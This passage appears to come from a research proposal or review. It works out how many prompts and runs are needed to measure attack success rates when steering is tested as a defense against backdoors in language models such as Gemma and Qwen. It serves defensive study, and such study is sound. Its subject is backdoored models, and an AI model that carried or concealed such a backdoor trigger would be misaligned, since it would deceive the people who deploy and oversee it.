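The number of prompts decides whether the test can tell these results apart. The 95% margin of error for a rate p measured on n prompts is about

1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n )

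With 200 prompts and an ASR of 50%, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 · √(0.25 / 200) = 0.069, or about 7 points either way. With the 50 prompts that Li and colleagues used for each comparison, it is 14 points. The most important comparison here involves four rates (steered and unsteered ASR in two models), which doubles the margin, so 200 prompts would give a margin of 14 points and about 1,600 would reduce it to 5. Using the same prompts for every version would probably reduce it further.

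In Kim and colleagues' tests, the ASR after plain fine-tuning had a standard deviation of 42 points across six attacks on Gemma and 45 on Qwen. The average over six attacks therefore has a standard error of about 17 points or more, however many prompts each attack gets. For this reason, the researchers should compare versions of the same backdoored model and report every backdoor separately. They should choose the steering strengths on two of the backdoors and test them on the other four, because a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tune the strength by watching the ASR.

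This would take little compute. At about 12 hours per run, training three versions of each of six models would take 216 hours, or nine days on one GPU.
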